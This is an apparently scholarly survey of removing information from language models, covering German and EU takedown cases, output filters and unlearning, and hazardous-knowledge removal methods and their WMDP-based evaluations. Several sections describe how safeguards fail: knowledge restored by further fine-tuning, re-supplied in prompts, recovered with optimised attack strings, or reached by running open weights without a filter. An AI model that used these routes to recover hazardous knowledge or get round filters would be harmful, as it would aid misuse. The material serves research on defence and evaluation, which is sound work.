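The Board applies the GDPR's reasonably-likely test to trained models too. If a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the training data or, where that is not possible, all of the data or the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued instead, in a July 2024 discussion paper, that a language model stores no personal data and that a request for erasure can therefore concern only a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

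What counts as the same information therefore depends on which right the claimant relies on. Copyright protects recognisable wording but not facts. The rules on reputation cover a false statement in any wording, but they cover a deduction only if readers can hardly avoid making it. Data protection law has the broadest coverage, because after *OT* it also includes sensitive facts that readers can only deduce.

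### The takedown test, part by part

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU Court allowed orders against equivalent posts if the message is essentially unchanged and the host does not have to assess each post independently. Both parts of that test have rough counterparts for a model.

| Part of the test | On a platform | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| The banned item | A stored post | An answer, or the weights that help produce it |
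| The elements named in the order | The person, the circumstances and the unlawful content | The target fact, written as a statement about a named person |
| The unchanged message | The new post says the same thing | The answer entails the target fact |
| No independent assessment | Software can find and match the post | Software can score the answer |
| Lawful uses | A caption that exposes the quotation as false | Answers that deny the statement, and everything else in the retain set |

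The named elements carry over best. LG München I's order against Google lists eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other, which looks much like a set of target facts. Google complained that the order did not specify which search queries it covered, but the judges answered that it did not need to because the statements were clear enough. A developer under such an order would have to prevent the statements whatever the question, so testing only the wording in the complaint would not be enough.

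The unchanged message also has a close technical equivalent in entailment scores and judges. The banned item is harder to carry over. A platform can show that a post is gone, but a model composes a new answer each time, so a developer can report only that the questions it tried did not bring the statement back. This was one of the problems the publishers' lawyers faced. Two searches six days apart produced different overviews, and a third search, after the lawyers had complained, produced another overview with similar claims.

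The limit on independent assessment hardly carries over. It comes from the ban on general monitoring, which protects hosts and their users' speech. Unlike a host, a developer chooses the training data and controls how the system produces its answers. For this reason, LG München I refused to compare OpenAI with a hosting platform in the GEMA case. In the overviews case, Google said full responsibility would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

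Freedom of expression still applies when a machine writes the text. In the overviews case, LG München I accepted that Google could invoke this freedom, but gave it less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The judges weighed only the interests of Google and the publishers. Users also have an interest in receiving accurate information, and a developer who blocks every mention of a complaint about a company may hide a justified complaint.

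The comparison with hosts is stronger when users supply the content, for example by pasting a defamatory post into a chatbot and asking for a translation. In the GEMA case, the court said that responsibility for a copy may shift to a user who provokes the output. It said that simple questions are not enough, but did not specify the threshold for provocation.

### The Künast meme as a set of questions

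The variants of the false quotation in which Renate Künast tells Germans to learn Turkish can serve as a test. LG Frankfurt defined the core of the violation as the impression that she had said it. The answers in the table are invented, and the last column covers the case of a developer who has tried to remove the quotation from the weights.

| Question | Possible answer | Same core? | Effect of removal |
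|---|---|---|---|
| What did Künast say about integration? | The invented sentence, word for word | Yes | Should prevent the answer |
| The same question with typing errors | The sentence in other words | Yes | May fail if the method suppressed only one wording |
| The same question in English | An English translation of the sentence | Yes, by its effect on readers | May fail in languages the developer did not test |
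| Did Künast really tell Germans to learn Turkish? | No, that quotation is false | No | May prevent a correct answer |
| What is Künast's attitude to immigrants? | She expects Germans to adapt to them | Probably not | Uncertain, as the model may infer this from other texts |
| Please translate this meme (the user pastes it in) | A translation of the text in the meme | Depends on whether the answer presents it as genuine | None |

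Translations are easier to classify in a model's output than they were under the Frankfurt order, which concerned memes containing a German sentence. An English answer that attributes the demand to Künast creates the same false impression as a German one. But removing information in one language often leaves it available in others, so a developer would have to test more languages than the one in the complaint.

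The most important question is whether the quotation is genuine. On Facebook, a caption that exposes the quotation as false takes the meme outside the ban. A chatbot can expose it as false only if the model, or a page it retrieves, contains both the quotation and the fact that somebody invented it. If the model has lost all trace of the quotation, the chatbot may answer "I don't know", or it might guess "yes" because a politician could plausibly have said something about language and integration.

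Standard unlearning methods are badly suited to this. Gradient ascent makes the target's words less probable, and the correction "Künast never said that integration begins when a German learns Turkish" uses nearly all of them. A developer could put such corrections in the retain set, but the forget and retain sets would then train the model in opposite directions on almost identical text. Training the model to give the correction would serve Künast better, but by most definitions that is not unlearning, because it changes what the model asserts without removing the quotation.

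The law of reputation therefore forbids a model from presenting a false statement as true, but does not require removing the statement if the model correctly labels it as false. Nora Tesselby's case is different because her epilepsy is real and disclosing it is what harms her. A chatbot discloses it even by answering, "I may not tell you that she has epilepsy."

### Blocking answers instead of changing the weights

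An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces it if it contains something forbidden. A related method blocks certain prompts before they reach the model. Both methods leave the weights unchanged, but they suit different notions of sameness.

| Notion | What a filter has to do | What it is likely to miss | What removal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Compare answers with a list of passages | Small changes in spelling or wording | Prevent recitation, if near-copies go too |
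| Same statement | Judge whether an answer asserts the statement | Unusual phrasing, or languages the judge handles badly | Work in some wordings and languages and fail in others |
| Same consequences | Recognise answers that together imply the target | Premises requested in separate conversations | Take out a premise, at some cost to other knowledge |
| Same capability | Judge what the answer would help someone do | A task split into harmless-looking questions | Weaken the skill for lawful users as well |

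Output is easy to check against a list of passages, but the check is also easy to evade, even by accident. In the chatbot's version of "Es schneit", the German word for "go" appeared as "gehn", "gehen" and "geh'n". A filter that required an exact match of the whole chorus would have missed at least some of these repetitions. A filter that looked for shorter matches would catch more of them, but would also block more lawful quotations.

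Under the same-statement standard, a filter has an advantage over removal because it can take context into account. A language model acting as the filter can read the whole answer and distinguish "Künast said" from "Künast never said". Meta did not want to employ people to make this kind of assessment. A chatbot's operator would have to make it for every relevant answer, and any mistake would either let the false quotation through or suppress the correction.

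A filter also covers content that never came from the weights, so one that checked for the eight banned statements could catch them whatever their source. Google's overviews drew on search results and added a connection that none of the linked pages contained. Unlearning can't remove a web page from a search index, and the model may not have stored any statement about the publishers to unlearn.

The filter's main weakness is that users can deduce a fact from answers that don't state it. Suppose one user asks who belongs to the Thursday group, and another asks whom the Halmer clinic admits to it. Neither answer mentions Nora Tesselby's illness, so a filter that checks one answer at a time would pass both. The operator could block the membership list, but someone would first have to work out which premises are dangerous, just as for deep unlearning. If the admission rule is public, users don't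 need to ask the model for it, so the filter would have only the membership list to check.

To block a statement, the operator also needs a record of it. This is harmless for a song or a false quotation. But to block every wording of the fact that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy, the filter needs an entry stating that fact, or data from which a program can reconstruct it. The operator would then be keeping a record of the illness she had asked it to forget. It could avoid this by storing only a hash value, but that would block only the exact wording.

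Courts may treat filters differently depending on the claim. In the English case, Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Blocking particular prompts would be a weaker defence against the Munich order on AI Overviews, which covers the statements whatever the query. A reliable filter on the answers might satisfy that order, because the order forbids Google to make the statements but doesn't specify how Google must avoid them.

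In the GEMA case, a filter could satisfy at most the second part of the order, which concerns the model's answers. LG München I held that a copy exists even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights. Lyrics that no user can see would still be in the model. Opinion 28/2024 leads to a similar result for personal data, since a filter makes the data harder to obtain by asking the model but does nothing to prevent direct extraction.

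A filter works as long as everyone has to use the model through the operator's service. If the operator publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

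## Which notion of sameness does removing hazardous knowledge need?

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons. Developers want to remove it to limit what users can do, whereas a takedown order protects someone from a message and succeeds once the message is gone. A model could lose a dangerous sentence in every wording and language and still help a weapons maker just as much.

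Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. For example, vaccine manufacturers and makers of biological weapons need some of the same knowledge (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

### A task that needs five pieces of knowledge

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from helping with a harmful task that requires five pieces of knowledge, A to E. A, B and C are in ordinary textbooks. D appears only in a few specialist papers. E appears in one technical report, though an expert could also work it out from B and C.

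| Notion | What the developer removes | What a user can still get from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | The passages that state D and E | D and E in other words |
| Same statement | D and E in every wording and language | A, B and C, and also E if the model can work it out |
| Same consequences | D and E, plus either B or C | The other textbook pieces, and help with any piece the user brings along |
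| Same capability | Any help that makes the task easier, whichever pieces it involves | Nothing that makes the task easier |

Only the last row matches the developer's purpose, but it doesn't say which texts or facts to remove.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the narrower removals could achieve. Without the model, a trained user has a 90% chance of mastering each textbook piece, and a beginner has a 50% chance. Both have a 20% chance of finding D and a 10% chance of finding E. With the full model, both users have a 99% chance of mastering each textbook piece, an 80% chance of finding D and a 70% chance of finding E. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting all five pieces is their product.

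| What the model can help with | Trained user | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no model) | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| All five pieces | 54% | 54% |
| All except D | 14% | 14% |
| All except D and E | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Removing D alone cuts the chance of success by three quarters, but a trained user is still about nine times as likely to succeed as without the model. Once E is removed too, the model hardly helps the trained user, so also removing the textbook pieces would achieve little for that user. A beginner is still almost eight times as likely to succeed as without the model, because it still teaches A, B and C. Whether a textbook chapter belongs in the forget set therefore depends on which users the developer is worried about. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren similarly asked how much sooner a country could build the bomb with the article's help.

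### What should a developer remove?

The most modest proposal is to remove a list of dangerous statements, in this case D and E. A developer can write the list down and an outsider can check it. Bogen and colleagues accept that some items belong on it on their own, such as the molecular structure of an especially dangerous virus. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small share of its training texts, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. This is a reason to think that removal can work for such facts.

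Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, object that a list of facts does not describe a capability. A fact is fairly local, while a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. They suggest that a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts, just as a model that has lost E could work it out from B and C.

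A developer could therefore also remove whatever implies the listed statements, as deep unlearning requires. This closes the gap in the list, but the premises are often knowledge that everyone else needs. Bogen and colleagues observe that school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would probably go too far.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same difficulty with animals. Suppose a model knows that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer who removes the concept of a tiger leaves "big" and "striped" in place, because the model needs them for zebras. Anyone can then describe a tiger to the model and ask questions about it.

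Others might prefer to remove a whole subfield. The best argument is that nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance. Shumailov and colleagues stress how hard it is to foresee what a model could infer from harmless knowledge. A subfield is also easier for software to recognise than an implication, and the developer doesn't have to write a detailed list of dangerous facts, which would itself be hazardous. This approach could hold back beginners the most, if the textbook pieces fall inside the subfield. But it takes the subject away from every student and doctor who uses the model.

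Bogen and colleagues doubt that any choice of texts can capture what people are worried about, because the danger depends partly on the user. One user may already have a recipe and need only an explanation of its finer points. Another may lack only one detail about a chemical reaction, harmless by itself, that a chemistry student might ask about for an exam. Some products, such as models that propose molecules for new drugs, are meant to lower the expertise a task requires. They think policymakers should stop expecting a general-purpose model that can do "everything but X", since nobody has managed to build a general-purpose computer like that either.

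Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and expect developers to redefine the target repeatedly, as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Some of their warnings go further than their evidence. For example, they say that removing one production route might lead a model to develop others that are harder to detect, but they describe no experiment in which this happened.

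When the target is a capability, the standard for success doesn't have to be the same as the instruction for removal. A developer can choose a list or a subfield to remove, then judge the result by how much the model still helps people with the task. This answers the obvious objection that a developer can't remove, and an auditor can't test for, something nobody has defined. Removing information under the narrower notions is a way to reduce that help, so a developer who reports only that D and E are gone hasn't yet said whether the removal worked.

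### Filtering the training data

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model is to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* built its filter by using a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. The resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms, according to the project's web page. A document is suspect if it contains at least two of them. The strong version of the filter discards every suspect document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it checks suspect documents with a small classifier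 before discarding any. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

Removing hazardous knowledge is much closer to removing a subfield than to removing a list of statements. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier finds 98% of the target texts, but only 44% of what it flags belongs to the target.

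O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to. The table shows how each method did on biology questions from WMDP and on the researchers' own test.

| Test | Trained on filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without any help | Much less knowledge than the unfiltered model | About as good, and better on multiple-choice questions |
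| After further training on Wikipedia text | No change | Protection soon fails |
| After further training on hazard-related text | Substantial resistance, even after 300 million tokens | Gives way far sooner |
| With a passage that contains the answer | Answers well | Struggles to answer |
| With both the hazard-related training and the passage | Answers | Answers |

When the test scored each answer separately, so the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no defense withstood the last test in the table.

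The researchers also tried teaching models false biology by adding rewritten versions of the hazardous documents to the final training phase. This didn't improve on filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

These models were not very capable even before the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped increasing the training once an unfiltered model could answer half of the standard multiple-choice questions, and models of the same size from other developers do better. They also concede that 300 million tokens is not much further training. Someone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable text. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly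 dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

Commercial developers filter their training data too. O'Brien and colleagues found several who mentioned it in 2025, but none who explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model kept its useful capabilities. Its accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, which left most of the measured harmful capability in place.

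### What medicine and biology lose

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of common sense, reading comprehension, 53 general subjects, and school and college biology. However, they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. The tests therefore provide little evidence of whether users such as virologists, who are the most likely to notice a loss, would find one.

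Shilov and colleagues measured the effect on neighbouring fields more directly. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The resulting model was worse than an unfiltered one at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because the biology articles had helped with those subjects. A strict filter also removed articles on those three subjects. This got rid of more biology, since medical articles contain plenty of it, but the further damage to the neighbouring fields outweighed that benefit.

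A more precise filter can reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their filter works on single tokens, so it can hide a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document. Models can learn from small fragments. An early language model picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents did.

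They also compared the filtered models by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, filtering whole documents was like cutting the training computation by a factor of about 30, and filtering tokens was like cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. These models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not noticeably decline in biology or other subjects.

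This is good evidence that a developer can separate two closely related fields, at least for small models and exam questions. But when the models trained with token filtering answered people's everyday health questions, a judge model rated their answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Medicine was only a stand-in for a dangerous field, but a developer who removed virology this thoroughly would presumably leave vaccine researchers with similarly poor answers.

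Unlearning after training can have the same effect if its forget set is too broad. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), which searches for harmless knowledge lost in this way, notes that the biology texts commonly used with representation misdirection come from a medical research database, and describes much of their content as benign.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to notice one in the code it writes, and that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject may not recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford partly address this concern. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the filtered models learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. But medical questions are usually easy to recognise. Spotting a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking question is harder, and may require some of the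 removed knowledge.

### Knowledge supplied again in the prompt

Users can also put missing knowledge back by explaining the concept in the prompt. The model then reasons with it as if it had never been removed. Shumailov and colleagues call this process "ununlearning." It works because language models can learn a task from a description or a few examples, without any change to their weights.

Retraining from scratch offers no protection, since a model trained on data that never mentions tigers can still follow a description of one. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs even if their unlearning is perfect. They add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

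Their paper relies on examples, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as the table above shows, so a model can understand a text about a subject it doesn't know. The test doesn't show how well the model could combine an unfamiliar fact with others over several steps, because the questions were designed to be easy with the abstract.

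One reply, persuasive when the user is an expert, is that a user who can supply the knowledge already has it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about web search. If a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the same tool without the model. In the five-piece example, a user who pastes in a paper containing D learns nothing about D that was not in the paper. But a beginner may have the paper and not understand it, and then the model's explanation is the help that matters. Bogen and colleagues had this kind of user in mind when they wrote about the recipe whose finer points need explaining.

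Shilov and colleagues accept that their own method is probably vulnerable too, but argue that removal should be one of several layers of defence. The layers partly complement one another. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, circuit breaking made it hard for the model to use a passage in the prompt, and filtering made it hard to train the knowledge back in. An attacker who both retrained the model and put a passage in the prompt got past the two layers. This matters mainly for models whose weights anyone can download.

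A successful prompt also does not by itself show whether the answers came from the model or from the prompt. Feng and colleagues calculate that an optimised string of 100 tokens, of a kind researchers use to draw out unlearned knowledge, can carry about 1,500 bits of information, which may be enough to contain the answers. The source matters a great deal to someone who has asked for a fact to be deleted, but it matters less for hazardous knowledge, because the user ends up with the same help.

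### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives every user a model without the hazardous knowledge. Some newer methods train a model on dual-use subjects but confine what it learns about them to a part that the developer can switch off.

Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of each layer of their Wikipedia model for biology. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only this part. For some articles on other subjects, the researchers switched this part off so that the rest of the model would work without it. The remaining articles, about 90% of the non-biology text, trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero.

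This removed more knowledge of biology than either the weak or the strict filter did, among models equally good at other subjects. It took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. Restoring biology to its original level took 350 steps of further training, the same as after strict filtering, compared with only 50 for a model treated with representation misdirection.

The method also works well when some documents are mislabelled, which is inevitable when software sorts billions of them. In a separate experiment, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The part of the model they kept learned only as much Spanish from these as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable part had begun to specialise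 in Spanish, it learned most of the Spanish in the unlabelled stories.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared core only some of the time. When the model is in use, the operator switches on the modules that each user is allowed to use. The model in their main experiment had 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so one training run allows 16 combinations of modules.

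Each subject's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction loss. A score of 1 means no loss of ability, and 0.6 means the ordinary model had reached that level after 60% of its training. GRAM's results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training compute as filtering. When only half the training texts had labels, switched-off subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

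A model may score 0.60 on a subject it no longer knows, because much of any text is ordinary language that it can predict without knowing the subject. Roland and colleagues suggest that this explains why scores for removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they tested only how well the models predict text, not whether a user could accomplish less with a module switched off, or whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

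These methods suit dual-use knowledge because they can make it available to some users and not others. A vaccine laboratory could have the virology module while the general public uses the model without it. Somebody must still decide which users to trust and which knowledge belongs in the module rather than the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a harmful capability from useful ones that overlap with it. In the five-piece example, A, B and C would most likely stay in the core, where the beginner can still ask about them.

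### Stronger reasoning and web search

Many models in 2026 can search the web and reason for a long time before they answer. O'Brien and colleagues' models could do neither, so their results don't show how much protection filtering would give a model that can do both. The five-piece example at least shows whether these abilities are likely to increase or reduce that protection.

Better reasoning makes E easier to recover from B and C, and search makes D easier to find in the specialist papers. Suppose a developer has removed both D and E. If search raises a user's chance of getting D from 20% to 60%, and better reasoning raises the chance of getting E from 10% to 50%, the chance of getting all five pieces rises from 1.9% to 29%. Removing the whole subfield might not help much, since a model that can look up D can also look up a textbook.

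The reply that people could search for the information themselves is weaker for such models, because a model can do more than run a query. It can go through hundreds of papers and pick out the one that matters. Recognising what was relevant was a large part of Howard Morland's achievement in the *Progressive* case.

However, a model that was never trained on a subject may understand its specialist literature poorly. A student who skipped the introductory course can find an advanced paper and still get little from it. If the same holds for models, removing a subfield would slow down a user even when every document is online. O'Brien and colleagues' questions were too easy to detect this effect. Testing for it would require tasks in which a model must understand several difficult papers together.

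Search also reduces the harm that removal does to legitimate users. A doctor whose model has lost its knowledge of a disease can have it look the disease up, so a wide removal harms medical use less than the exam scores suggest. Access to hazardous knowledge then depends on the model's sources rather than its weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts. This works only while the company runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to whatever sources they like.

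If a model reasons well and has open access to the web, removing a piece of knowledge achieves most when the piece is hard to find and hard to work out from what remains. In the example, A, B and C aren't worth removing because they are in every library, and E probably isn't either, because it follows from two of them. D is worth removing only if the specialist papers are hard to get.

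## Do current evaluations measure what hazardous-knowledge removal needs?

Removing hazardous knowledge works if people can do less harm with the model afterwards. Researchers usually judge the removal by the model's score on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

### A quiz that stands in for dangerous knowledge

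WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions that the attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

A public test can't include truly dangerous information, so Li and colleagues chose questions about a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of it. They assumed that a model without this knowledge would lack the dangerous knowledge too. In the five-piece example, the quiz would cover something close to D, not D itself.

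The public biosecurity questions are a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive questions by the same writers. Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 questions withheld as too sensitive, both before and after unlearning. This comparison does not measure whether unlearning reduces how much the model helps people with a task.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the steps. The first claim is plausible for an unaltered model, but training a model to score low can reduce its score without removing the knowledge.

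### How RMU changes a model

Li and colleagues published the quiz together with representation misdirection (RMU), the removal method used in many of the experiments described earlier. When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU disrupts these states for hazardous texts and is meant to preserve them for all other texts.

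Let *h*(*t*) be the state for token *t* at one chosen layer, and *h*₀(*t*) the state in the original model. The method picks a random direction *u* and trains the model to reduce

loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over hazardous texts + α × average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over harmless texts

The first term pulls the state of every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, and *c* sets how large that state becomes. The second term keeps the states of harmless tokens where they were, and α sets the weight of this term. An earlier version of the method steered the states in a "novice" direction, but Li and colleagues found that the method worked because of the states' size. Later layers cannot process states that large.

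RMU changes the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so any facts stored in other layers are presumably still in place. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

The table gives their 2024 results as percentages, before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns show results for parts of it.

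| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

MMLU scores fell by at most two points, but two of the models lost almost all their knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia articles as the harmless texts, because texts on neighbouring subjects tended to bring the removed knowledge back. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

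The practice has changed little since. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures removal by WMDP accuracy and damage by MMLU, on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats accuracy close to chance as success, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether a model has "truly forgotten" the knowledge. Meanwhile, models have become better at answering WMDP questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the hazards of a coding model, reports biosecurity scores of 78% to 86% for four open models.

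### Why a score near chance settles little

If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, a biosecurity score of 31.2% means that it knows about 8% of the answers, or roughly 105 of the 1,273, compared with about 657 before removal. We can't tell from the average which 105 it still knows. The quiz also weights every question equally, even though keeping D would matter far more than keeping A in the five-piece example.

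Some WMDP questions test harmless knowledge, and a model that has lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer them as well as before. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions to test nothing dangerous. The model in that experiment, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58% accuracy. Perfect removal would leave it at about 30% if its accuracy on those 20 questions was also 58%, or at about 37% if it had known all 20 answers. A method that lowers accuracy to 25%, the chance level, has removed too much, but the usual scoring ranks it above perfect removal.

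*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) defines effectiveness as 1 minus WMDP accuracy and treats higher values as always better. Random guessing scores 0.75 on this measure. A model can score reliably higher only by avoiding the right answers, which requires it to still have some information about them.

A method can also lower the score to chance while leaving all the knowledge in the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point. The method redirects the model's internal states as the model answers and doesn't change the weights, so, like an output filter, it gives no protection once the weights are public.

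A quiz can also detect hazardous knowledge that a model no longer writes out. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a method cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on the cybersecurity quiz only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the model had mainly learned to refuse. The quiz was therefore the better test of removal in this case.

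Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, question whether the WMDP quiz matches the texts that developers use as the forget set. They searched the documents that come with WMDP for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biosecurity answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches, and only one of the documents contained information close to the answer. In another match, the shared word was "address", which meant a network device's identifier in the document and a memory location in the question.

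They estimate from this that the documents teach the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46.1% is closer to 9%, and five questions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the mismatch seems real. Some of the questions ask what a piece of code does, which takes skill more than recall. A method that removes only what the documents contain will therefore barely lower the score, while one that disrupts the whole subject, as RMU does, can lower it a lot. The cybersecurity part of WMDP is closer to the same-capability standard than to the same-statement standard, though it tests the capability only through quiz questions.

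### Attacks and neighbouring knowledge

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) added two tests to WMDP to create WMDP++. The first uses several kinds of prompts designed to bring the knowledge back and reports the worst result. The second consists of 100 harmless questions per subject that are closely related to the dangerous ones. The table shows some of the biosecurity results, as percentages.

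| Model and method | WMDP | WMDP, worst case under attack | MMLU | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66 | – | 59 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32 | 36 | 58 | 47 |

On the plain quiz, RMU and SimNPO look equally good on Llama 3. Under attack, the SimNPO version recovered most of the original score, while the RMU version's score hardly changed. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU removes knowledge more robustly. But the RMU version also scored no better than chance on the harmless questions and lost 20 points on MMLU, so part of its resistance may come from general damage to the model rather than from removal of the hazardous knowledge.

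The Zephyr results are the clearest evidence that MMLU misses collateral harm. Zephyr's MMLU score fell by about one point, while its accuracy on the nearby questions halved. GPT-5.2 wrote those questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. The questions are supposed to be at doctoral level, yet two small models from 2023 and 2024 answered nearly all the biology ones correctly, so they may be easy or have answer options that contain hints. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than its direction, which agrees with the virology losses Li and colleagues found.

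### Tests that supply the answers

The worst results under attack came mostly from optimised prompts, strings of tokens that a program adjusts until the model gives the desired answers. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can hold enough information to encode many of the quiz answers, and they tested whether this could happen. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on the biosecurity questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a string. When they put this string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not had the extra training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

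They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge into a model. This is possible, but the string may also have helped a weak model handle the question format, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

One result from Diamant and colleagues is less open to the objection. They treated Zephyr-7B with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to avoid words that would mark it as an expert. The treated model scored 27% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. When the prompt began with a few solved questions from school and college biology, it scored 56%, compared with 64% for the original model with the same examples. Ordinary biology questions are unlikely to contain the answers to WMDP, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. Zephyr models treated with the other four methods stayed close to chance in this test.

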